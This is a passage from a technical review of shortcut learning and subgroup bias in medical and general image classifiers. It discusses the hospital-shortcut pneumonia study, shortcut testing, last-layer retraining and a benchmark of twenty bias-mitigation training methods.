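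The combined score does not prove that the model learned this rule, because the model trained only on Mount Sinai images also did better on the combined set than on either part, and it could not have learned to link hospital with diagnosis. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, but the prevalence at each hospital varied. The second column, calculated from the prevalences, gives the AUC of a model that predicts from the hospital alone.

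| Prevalence, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, since only the correlation changed and the score on the two training hospitals rose with it, whichever hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals are nearly 0.2 wide. In the earlier experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so a model can learn a shortcut and still gain from more varied data.

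A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

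Shortcuts can also arise in data from a single hospital. Another network perfectly separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was less common in the emergency department's X-rays (32.8%) than in the wards' (41.1%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images afterwards.

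### Recognising the treatment

Testing a classifier at another hospital can expose a shortcut specific to the original hospital, but not one that works in every hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a likely example in a network trained on the NIH images to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

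The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

The comparison does not quite prove that the network relied on the drains, because cases with and without them may also differ in how visible the pneumothorax is. Digitally removing the drains and checking whether the scores fell would be a more direct test. Other results in the paper show that a model can perform worse on a subgroup even when there is no obvious shortcut. A hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases.

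Nobody had labelled the drains before this review. To see whether software could have found the problem, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few errors. The same method failed to separate the relevant subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays, so it can help with human review but not replace it.

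### Shortcut testing

Age and sex are harder to judge as shortcuts than a metal token, because they can affect the risk of a disease. Networks also pick them up easily. Researchers often check whether a disease model encodes a trait such as race by freezing its feature extractor and training a new final layer to predict that trait. If the new layer succeeds, the model encodes the trait.

Glocker and colleagues point out that this does not prove the model uses race to predict disease. Suppose two features describe a set of coloured shapes. One weighted sum of the features may reveal the colour and another the shape, even if colour and shape are unrelated. A network trained to predict the colour would then encode the shape perfectly without using the shape in its predictions.

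Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed changing the encoding and seeing whether the performance gap changes with it. For effusion and age, the test works as follows:

1. Train a disease model and measure how its true- and false-positive rates change with age. The researchers fitted a curve to each rate and averaged the sizes of the two slopes. A score of 0.01 means that performance changes by about 10.5% per decade of age.
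2. Measure how strongly the model encodes age, using a new final layer on the frozen features. For the effusion model, the predicted age was off by 11.9 years on average. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age gave 6.4.
3. Train many more versions with a second output that predicts age. Strengthening this output's gradient makes the features encode age more strongly. Reversing the gradient makes them encode it less, as in the adversarial training on CIFAR-10S. The researchers used 25 settings and trained five models with each.
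4. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the encoding and the performance gap across the rest.

The table gives the results. A positive correlation means that the gap grows as the encoding gets stronger. The researchers made the skewed and balanced versions by dropping selected patients from the NIH data. The acne model came from a separate dermatology project, and the last row shows results for predicting an enlarged heart with CheXpert.

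| Task and attribute | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, skewed data | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne and age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |
| Enlarged heart and race | not applicable | 0.47 | below 0.001 |

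A positive result indicates that the performance gap depends at least partly on the encoded attribute, so weakening the encoding or the correlation in the data should narrow it. On the skewed data, reversing the gradient roughly halved the gap and lowered the AUC only slightly. Balancing the data almost removed the gap and left the AUC unchanged.

A negative result suggests that a shortcut is not the main cause. The acne model encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients, but changing how it encoded age made no clear difference. In such cases, Brown and colleagues suggest looking for differences in how a condition appears, too few examples of some patients, or unreliable labels.

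The experiment also shows that measuring how well a model encodes age is not enough to detect a shortcut. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on skewed data.

Weak results are hard to interpret. The correlations of 0.22 for effusion and 0.18 for acne are nearly the same, but only one counts as a shortcut because they fall on opposite sides of p = 0.05. The test's sample is the set of trained models, not the patients, so training more models could make even a tiny correlation significant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut without measuring how much harm it does.

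Gradient reversal may also remove information about the disease, just as it removed information about the object class on CIFAR-10S. The gap between groups may then shrink only because the model is closer to guessing for everyone. The minimum AUC limits this problem but does not eliminate it. The result for race and enlarged hearts is more convincing, because some of the fairer models performed as well as the original.

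The test also needs attribute labels, enough patients in every group, and an intervention that varies the model's encoding of the attribute over a wide range. It cannot rule out a second cause of unfairness alongside a shortcut, or show whether a model's use of age is medically justified. Brown and colleagues count that use as a shortcut if it affects fairness without "considerably" improving performance, and they leave the user to define "considerably".

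### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same link on a larger scale, with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. They compared groups of patients by how often the models made the error most likely to delay treatment, which was missing a disease or, for models that predict "no finding", calling an ill patient healthy. The rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups.

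Models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than Brown and colleagues' test provides, because the models differed in their general training settings, and a setting that makes a network learn more of everything might increase both the encoding and the gap.

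Within MIMIC-CXR, models with standard training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap at a similar AUC. But for the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

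The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections and compared each model's gap on those collections with its gap on MIMIC-CXR, for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. The two gaps had a correlation of 0.98 for effusion and age, but the correlation was negative for five combinations, which means that models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. AUC, by contrast, carried over consistently.

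For example, one model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Testing the model only at Stanford would not have revealed this difference.

Yang and colleagues recommend that developers with no data from the new hospital choose the model that encodes the attribute least, rather than the one with the smallest gap on the original data. On average over 42 tests, this led to smaller gaps elsewhere, and adversarial training did best among the training methods. The reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$ greatly overstates the certainty. Forty-two tests are too few to produce a value that small, so it must come from comparing the 1,000 resampled averages.

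### Other causes of a gap

Some gaps have causes other than scarcity or a shortcut. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) distinguish three ways medical data can differ between groups. Each difference can be harmless or harmful, depending on whether it will persist where the model is used.

| What differs between groups | Example where the model should use the difference | Example where it should not | Suggested remedy for the harmful case |
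|---|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to clinics distorts how common skin disease appears in each racial group | Collect more data, rebalance, or remove the attribute from the features |
| How the disease looks | Breast density changes how breast cancer appears in men and women | Some regions send patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease | Collect better data |
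| How doctors or software label it | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software reads English medical reports more accurately than Spanish ones | Relabel everyone in the same way |

The harmful case in the first row is an ordinary spurious correlation, which causes Type II bias. The cases in the second and third rows fit neither type. If a disease is harder to see in one group, an accuracy gap will remain even when the groups have equal numbers of images and equal base rates. Jones and colleagues therefore warn against treating such a gap as proof of a faulty model.

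Labelling differences can create a gap in measured performance between hospitals even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia correctly in every X-ray, but a fifth of one hospital's positive labels are wrong. The model's measured true-positive rate there will be 80%. Something similar may have affected the pneumonia study, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say this could partly explain the hospital's high prevalence of pneumonia, along with its many seriously ill patients.

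Researchers cannot always tell from the published data which cause is responsible. Jones and colleagues give pairs of examples with the same statistical pattern, where the model should use the attribute in only one example of each pair. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the hospitals selected, scanned and diagnosed their patients.

The make-up of the test set also matters. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all patients so that the overall false-positive rate was 20%. On CheXpert, their "no finding" model misclassified 23% of ill Black patients as healthy, compared with 20% of ill White patients. It also correctly classified 84% of healthy Black patients, compared with 79% of healthy White patients, so it was more likely to classify Black patients as healthy but no worse at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

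They then resampled the test set so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. The false-positive rate became 20% for every group. Prevalence alone is unlikely to explain the change, since a false-positive rate is calculated only among patients without the label. Age is a more plausible explanation, because the Black patients were 5 to 8 years younger on average and the model may be more likely to classify younger patients as healthy. For effusion, a difference between the groups remained after resampling.

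Glocker and colleagues also tested the MIMIC-CXR model on CheXpert and the CheXpert model on MIMIC-CXR, and found much the same differences. They take this as a sign that the test data, rather than the model, may be responsible. But both models could have learned the same shortcut, because effusion was less common among Black than White patients in both collections (33% against 41% in CheXpert, and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR).

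### Separating disease from sex

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) benchmarked several remedies for shortcut learning on effusion in CheXpert. Müller and Berens selected training images so that 95% followed a correlation between sex and effusion, while both sexes and both diagnoses remained about equally common. One test set had no such correlation. Another reversed it, so that 95% of its images showed the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training.

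Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training. Disentanglement instead splits the features into two parts, $z_1$ for effusion and $z_2$ for sex, and trains the network to minimise

$$\tfrac12\big(\ell_{\text{effusion}} + \ell_{\text{sex}}\big) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $D$ measures the dependence between the parts and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For $D$, the researchers tried mutual information, estimated by an additional network, and distance correlation, which checks whether images that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. They also tested adversarial training.

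| Method | AUC, no correlation | AUC, reversed correlation | Accuracy of predicting sex from the effusion features | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
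| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 |

The standard model's two AUCs also give a rough estimate of how well it ranks patients of the same sex. Let $s$ be the AUC for pairs of the same sex, $a$ for pairs in which both patients follow the training correlation, and $c$ for pairs in which neither does. If all four cells are equally large in the test without a correlation, then

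$$\tfrac14 a + \tfrac12 s + \tfrac14 c = 0.79, \qquad 0.0025\,a + 0.095\,s + 0.9025\,c = 0.46$$

The model should rank pairs that follow the correlation almost perfectly, so $a$ is close to 1, which gives $c \approx 0.41$ and $s \approx 0.87$. Within each sex, the standard model was therefore about as good as the best remedies, and nearly all of its failure came from comparing men with women. An audit that reported a separate AUC for each sex could easily have missed this shortcut.

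Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works best. On CheXpert, rebalancing with distance correlation had no real advantage in AUC over rebalancing alone, since the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The combination did remove more information about sex from the effusion features. The evidence that it improves predictions comes mainly from retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. When the correlation was reversed, the combination scored 0.98 on these scans and rebalancing alone scored 0.90, although the score for rebalancing alone varied widely between runs.

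A third disentanglement penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, did worse than standard training on CheXpert when the test set had no correlation (0.74). The researchers suggest that measures of this kind may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. The penalty may also have a more basic problem, because it measures whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ were identical, they would satisfy the penalty while sharing all their information.

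All these remedies require someone to identify the shortcut and label it in the training images. Müller and Berens cite a COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones came from other hospitals. Models trained on such data can rely on side markers, written annotations or image borders, and removing one of these cues may only lead them to use another.

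## Twenty training methods compared across kinds of bias

The results for each remedy so far cover only a few datasets, so it is hard to tell whether a method that works against a shortcut also helps an underrepresented group. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023), the source of the first section's measures of skew, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. The methods often helped against Type II bias but hardly ever against Type I. Part of this difference comes from running the methods without attribute labels.

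### Three factors and four kinds of skew

Yang and colleagues describe an image by its core features, such as the shape of a bird, and an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a class into three factors:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the core features indicate the class, and Yang and colleagues assume that it is the same in training and testing. The second compares how common the attribute is in that class with how common it is among all images with the same core features. The third is the class's share of the images.

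Suppose a Waterbirds image shows a bird whose shape fits both classes equally well, on a land background. The attribute factor favours "landbird" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, and the class factor favours it by 3,682 to 1,113, or 3.3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 62 to 1 in the training data, whereas the odds would be even in a test set with four cells of equal size.

| Skew in the training set | Effect on the formula |
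|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute factor favours the class that the attribute usually accompanies |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is rare, whatever the class |
| Class imbalance | The class factor favours the larger class |
| Unseen attributes | The training set contains no images from which to estimate the attribute factor |

Attribute imbalance usually causes Type I bias, and spurious correlation usually causes Type II. Class imbalance fits neither type, because it concerns the label alone. An attribute value missing from every class is an extreme case of scarcity. If it is missing from only some classes, it is also an extreme case of correlation, as happens in NICO++, which has 60 classes photographed in six settings, such as grass and dim light. The attribute factor for a missing combination is zero, so a model that followed the formula exactly would never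 predict that class in that setting.

The formula explains correlation better than scarcity. In the first section's scarce set, 5% of each class is grey, so the attribute factor for grey images is 0.05/0.05, or 1, and has no effect. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that attribute imbalance lowers a model's confidence on images with the rare value. Bayes' rule describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data, which this kind of scarcity would not harm. A real network does worse on the rare group because it has to learn that group's core features from few examples.

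A theoretical model in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same property. It gives the accuracy of the best linear classifier for any mix of the four cells, assuming normally distributed features. With equal cells, accuracy on balanced test data was 92.1%. A tenth of the 117,649 mixes tried reached about 91.8% or more, including some that were far from balanced. If the classes are equal in size and the attribute is independent of the label, the best classifier ignores the attribute, so accuracy stays at 92.1% however rare one attribute value is. The model assumes unlimited data and the same core feature in every group, so it leaves out the main reasons scarcity does harm.

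### Results without attribute labels

Nine of the 12 datasets contain images and three contain text. For each method, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, picked the one that performed best on validation data, and repeated the training three times.

The main results assume that the attribute is unlabelled in both the training and validation sets, so methods designed to balance cells have to balance classes instead. Three methods cannot run without attribute labels, which leaves 17. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of them. Classifier retraining (CRT) freezes the feature extractor after standard training and retrains the final layer on the training images, drawing equally from each class. DFR also retrains the final layer, but on validation images.

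| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1% | 57.6% | 82.1% | 66.4% | 68.6% | 41.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 82.6% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 60.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 74.3% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 74.6% |
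| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 63.8% | 67.1% | 75.8% |

MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the text contains a negation. In the two X-ray collections, the label is whether the patient is free of disease, and the attribute combines race and sex.

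DFR scored 19.9 points higher than standard training on Waterbirds, but no method gained more than 0.1 points on MIMIC-CXR. Most MIMIC-CXR scores were within two points of standard training, but the two methods that involve finding a network's mistakes, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure, did worse.

Several methods gained more than 30 points on CheXpert, which seems to contradict this pattern because its attribute groups are also uneven. They probably gained by correcting the class imbalance, since none of the methods had labels for race or sex, and only about 10% of CheXpert's images show patients without disease, compared with about 40% in MIMIC-CXR. The reported averages from a separate set of runs imply that standard training recognised about 90% of the ill patients and 55% of the healthy ones, while Group DRO recognised about 79% of each.

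(The main table is unreliable for three other datasets. Standard training scores 80.4% on MIMICNotes, a set of clinical notes, but only 18.7% in an appendix that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Since standard training never uses attribute labels, the appendix score should be at least as high. CXRMultisite and Living17 show the same problem, so some of these figures are probably for a different measure.)

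### The final layer and the feature extractor

The methods that retrain only the final layer had the highest average scores. To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the final layer separately, each in the standard way or with balanced data. They sorted the datasets by their dominant kind of skew and averaged the changes in worst-group accuracy.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
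|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

The likely explanation is DFR's premise that a network trained on correlated data learns the features it needs but weights them wrongly. Taking logarithms turns the three factors of Bayes' rule into a sum, and the final layer also computes a sum, so retraining that layer can reduce the weight on the background and correct the preference for the larger class. It cannot supply core features that the network never learned for a scarce group, because learning those requires training the extractor.

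The explanation is plausible, but the 0.0 is weak evidence for it. By default, Yang and colleagues report results without attribute labels, in which case "balanced" means equal classes. They list only two datasets, MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, as having attribute imbalance and no other skew. The classes in both are already nearly equal, with normalised entropies of 0.99 and 0.97, so balancing them would barely improve the final layer even if the features were excellent.

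Class imbalance may also account for much of the 8.1 points. CRT gained 7.2 points on Waterbirds and 12.0 on CelebA, both of which have one small class. It gained just 1.0 on MetaShift, the only dataset listed as having a spurious correlation and no other skew. However, standard training already did well on MetaShift, which left less room for improvement.

Which kind of skew each dataset represents is also debatable. By attribute, MIMIC-CXR is more balanced than Waterbirds, with a normalised entropy of 0.90 compared with 0.82, and its smallest cell has 7,846 images compared with 56, so it is a poor test of how methods handle scarce groups. MultiNLI is much less balanced, at 0.37, but negation is also correlated with contradiction. The Cramér's V is 0.25, not far below the 0.31 for sex and hair colour in CelebA, which Yang and colleagues list as having a spurious correlation.

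The 1.1-point gain from balancing the feature extractor is small. On MultiNLI alone, the results of standard training had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs.

### Results with attribute labels

Yang and colleagues also ran the methods with attribute labels, which let the methods balance cells. They chose settings for these runs by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the scores are optimistic.

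| Method | Part it changes | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 69.1% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Whole network | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Resampling | Whole network | 77.7% | 87.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| CRT | Final layer | 79.7% | 87.2% | 70.7% | 71.0% |
| DFR | Final layer | 91.0% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

These results support the contrast better than the 1.1 points do. Group DRO gained 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR, while DFR gained 1.7 on MultiNLI and nothing on MIMIC-CXR. On Waterbirds, DFR gained more than twice as much as Group DRO. However, several methods helped with attribute imbalance once they had attribute labels, including CRT, which changes only the final layer, so "no method helps with attribute imbalance" is too strong a conclusion.

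On MIMIC-CXR, Group DRO probably shifted errors from the worst cell to others, since the overall AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.837. Its gain there may therefore not come from better features. Group DRO also had a gain on MultiNLI, but there the AUC and average accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Balancing by race and sex also helps only if race and sex define the patients for whom the model fails. The pneumothorax model in the previous section did worst on patients without a chest drain, a group that demographic labels would not have identified. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that the choice of groups can determine whether a method works, and advises looking for the cause of a bias before choosing a remedy.

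### Later tests of the contrast

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested when retraining the final layer helps. They made the classes equal in size and varied the size of the rare cells from 5% to 100% of the common ones, in the training set and in the held-out set used for retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. In those cases, worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained on data as balanced as the held-out set. This supports the explanation for correlated data, because a new final layer could not have come close to that accuracy if the earlier layers had not learned the necessary features.

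Their results also help explain how DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds without attribute labels. The Waterbirds validation set is more balanced across cells than the training set, so retraining on validation images weakens the correlation even without background labels. CRT, which reuses the training images, reached only 76.3%. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that standard training did better than every version of final-layer retraining with balanced classes, in line with the earlier result of no gain.

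Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for such results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. On MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning set contained only older patients or none. But in a collection of skin images, accuracy on images from one source fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning set had none from that source. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted how much the group would benefit from more images.

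They propose that what matters is how far apart the groups lie in the network's features. Suppose that, within each class, the probability that an image's features fall in any given region differs between groups $a$ and $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$. A final layer assigns class $y$ to one such region, so

$$\big|P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,A=a)-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,A=b)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every possible final layer. If $\varepsilon$ is small, retraining the layer cannot open or close a large gap between the groups. From this, Alloula and colleagues derive a limit on how much a group's share of the retraining data can matter.

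If balancing does not improve the final layer, the features may be poor for the scarce group, or they may work equally well for both groups. In the second case, low accuracy in the worst cell would have another cause, such as unreliable labels or a disease that is hard to see in anyone. More images of the scarce group would help only in the first case. Measuring the distance between the groups in feature space before collecting data takes little effort and can show which case is more likely.

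Other work suggests that the extractor may need changes when the problem is a correlation. In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a small set with attribute labels, gave rare cells extra weight and trained the network to keep its loss low even after small harmful changes to its parameters. Applying this to the whole network worked significantly better than applying it to the final layer alone. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also reports improvements from penalising spurious cues in the features. Both results are compatible with the −0.3 in the benchmark, which measures only the effect of rebalancing the extractor's training data.

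Generated images may make final-layer retraining possible without attribute labels. *SAGE* (2026) ran DFR on generated images and reached at most 88.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.7% using a hand-balanced set of real images. On CelebA, DFR reached up to 82.6% with generated images and 62.8% with real ones. The 62.8% is surprisingly low, though, since DFR with attribute labels reached 90.4% on CelebA in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

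### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. Yang and colleagues found that, on several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class.

For example, in the CheXpert runs with attribute labels, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 74.5% but lowered worst-case precision from 37.6% to 28.3%. The table gives approximate numbers for 1,000 patients, 100 of them healthy, calculated from the average accuracies.

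| | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients called healthy | 55 | 79 |
| Ill patients called healthy | 86 | 190 |

Group DRO correctly cleared 24 more healthy patients but wrongly cleared about 100 more ill ones. Although its worst-group accuracy was better, it would be the more dangerous model if a hospital used it to decide whose X-ray could wait.

Yang and colleagues' results include an exception to the trade-off they call fundamental. On Waterbirds with attribute labels, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. A model that starts to rely on the bird instead of the background can miss fewer members of the smaller class and also raise fewer false alarms, whereas one that only becomes readier to predict that class recognises more of its members but raises more false alarms.

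### Choosing a model without attribute labels

Methods that train without attribute labels usually still need them on the validation images to choose settings by worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for choosing a model without attribute labels, measuring how far each chosen model's worst-group accuracy fell short of the best available.

| Criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
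|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 30.9 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, had the smallest average loss of all 14. It worked well on CheXpert because the worst cell is probably in the smaller class, so a model that does badly on that cell also does badly on the class. On MetaShift, where the classes are about equal in size, it was hardly better than overall accuracy.

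The criterion can also miss a shortcut completely. Suppose the validation images have the same skew as the first section's correlated set, in which 95% of the images in each class have the usual shade. A model that uses only colour is right on 95% of each class. A model that recognises shapes with 94% accuracy in every cell would score lower and be rejected under the criterion. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its validation set is more balanced than its training set. A team that doesn't know what shortcut its data contains is unlikely to have such a validation set.

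In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) use the trained network to look for the missing groups. They retrain the final layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss images in each class, taken from half of the validation images. They split each class in the other half into two "environments" according to the original network's predictions, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

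On datasets with spurious correlations, the rare cell's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between a class's two environments, enough to reveal many models that relied on the shortcut. The approach depends on the shortcut having a detectable effect on the network's predictions. Ghaznavi and colleagues report results on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a set of online comments they use as an example of class imbalance, for a version that still needs group labels to choose the settings.

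## Pretrained and web-trained image models

Developers now usually build an image classifier by taking a network pretrained on millions or billions of general images and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Either dataset can contain too few images of a group or a correlation between an attribute and the label. Developers can rarely change the pretraining dataset, so it matters whether a better fine-tuning dataset can undo its biases.

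### Correlations learned in pretraining

In their 2023 paper on pretrained models, Wang and Russakovsky tested this for both types of bias by fine-tuning every layer of a ResNet-50. To get a strongly biased starting point, they pretrained one network to tell men from women in CelebA portraits. As controls, they pretrained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces, respectively. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 portraits to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured the gap in false positive rates between women and men.

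The network pretrained on sex was more biased than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), but not for the other seven.

The strength of the correlation in the fine-tuning data explains part of the difference, as does salience, which is how easily a network learns the attribute compared with sex. To measure salience, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on portraits in which the attribute and sex always coincided, then tested which one it recognised better when they did not. Stronger correlations and less salient attributes were both associated with more inherited bias, though the confidence intervals were wide. This fits the account of shortcuts given for CIFAR-10S, since a network that already has features for sex can use them at once but still has to learn what eye bags look like.

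The number of fine-tuning images also mattered. Pretraining on sex stopped making a difference at about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags. With few images, a network without any pretraining was less biased but far less accurate. More data did not always help, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the two starting points on a version of COCO in which the objects strongly predicted a person's sex. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that the network kept the correlation because it was so useful in this dataset.

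They next changed the fine-tuning data but not the test data. In the original data, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table shows results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, after they either swapped in new images or only reweighted the existing ones. The gap is how much more often the model wrongly reported eye bags on men than on women.

| Women's share of people with eye bags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
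|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Raising the share of women among people with eye bags from 20% to 30% nearly halved the gap without lowering AUC. The change is larger than it sounds, because it cuts the ratio of men to women from 4:1 to 2.3:1. With only 128 fine-tuning images, reducing the gap took a bigger shift.

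The experiment shows that a developer can pick the most accurate pretrained network and deal with the bias afterwards, wherever the bias came from. It does not show how much of the 46-point gap came from pretraining, because the fine-tuning set had its own 4-to-1 skew, which could have produced much of the gap in any network.

### Appearances missing from pretraining

To study underrepresentation, Wang and Russakovsky used labels that cover two different appearances, such as "light hair" for both blond and brown hair. They pretrained one network to recognise only the first appearance and another to recognise only the second, then fine-tuned both on the combined label. They measured bias by how much worse the first network did on the second appearance, which it had not learned in pretraining. Over 12 such pairs, its AUC was 0.124 lower after fine-tuning on 128 images, with the positives split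 evenly between the two appearances. With 1,024 images, the difference shrank to 0.036.

They then made the second appearance scarce in fine-tuning too, at 10% of the positive images. Raising its share to 30% brought the first network up to the second's level in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

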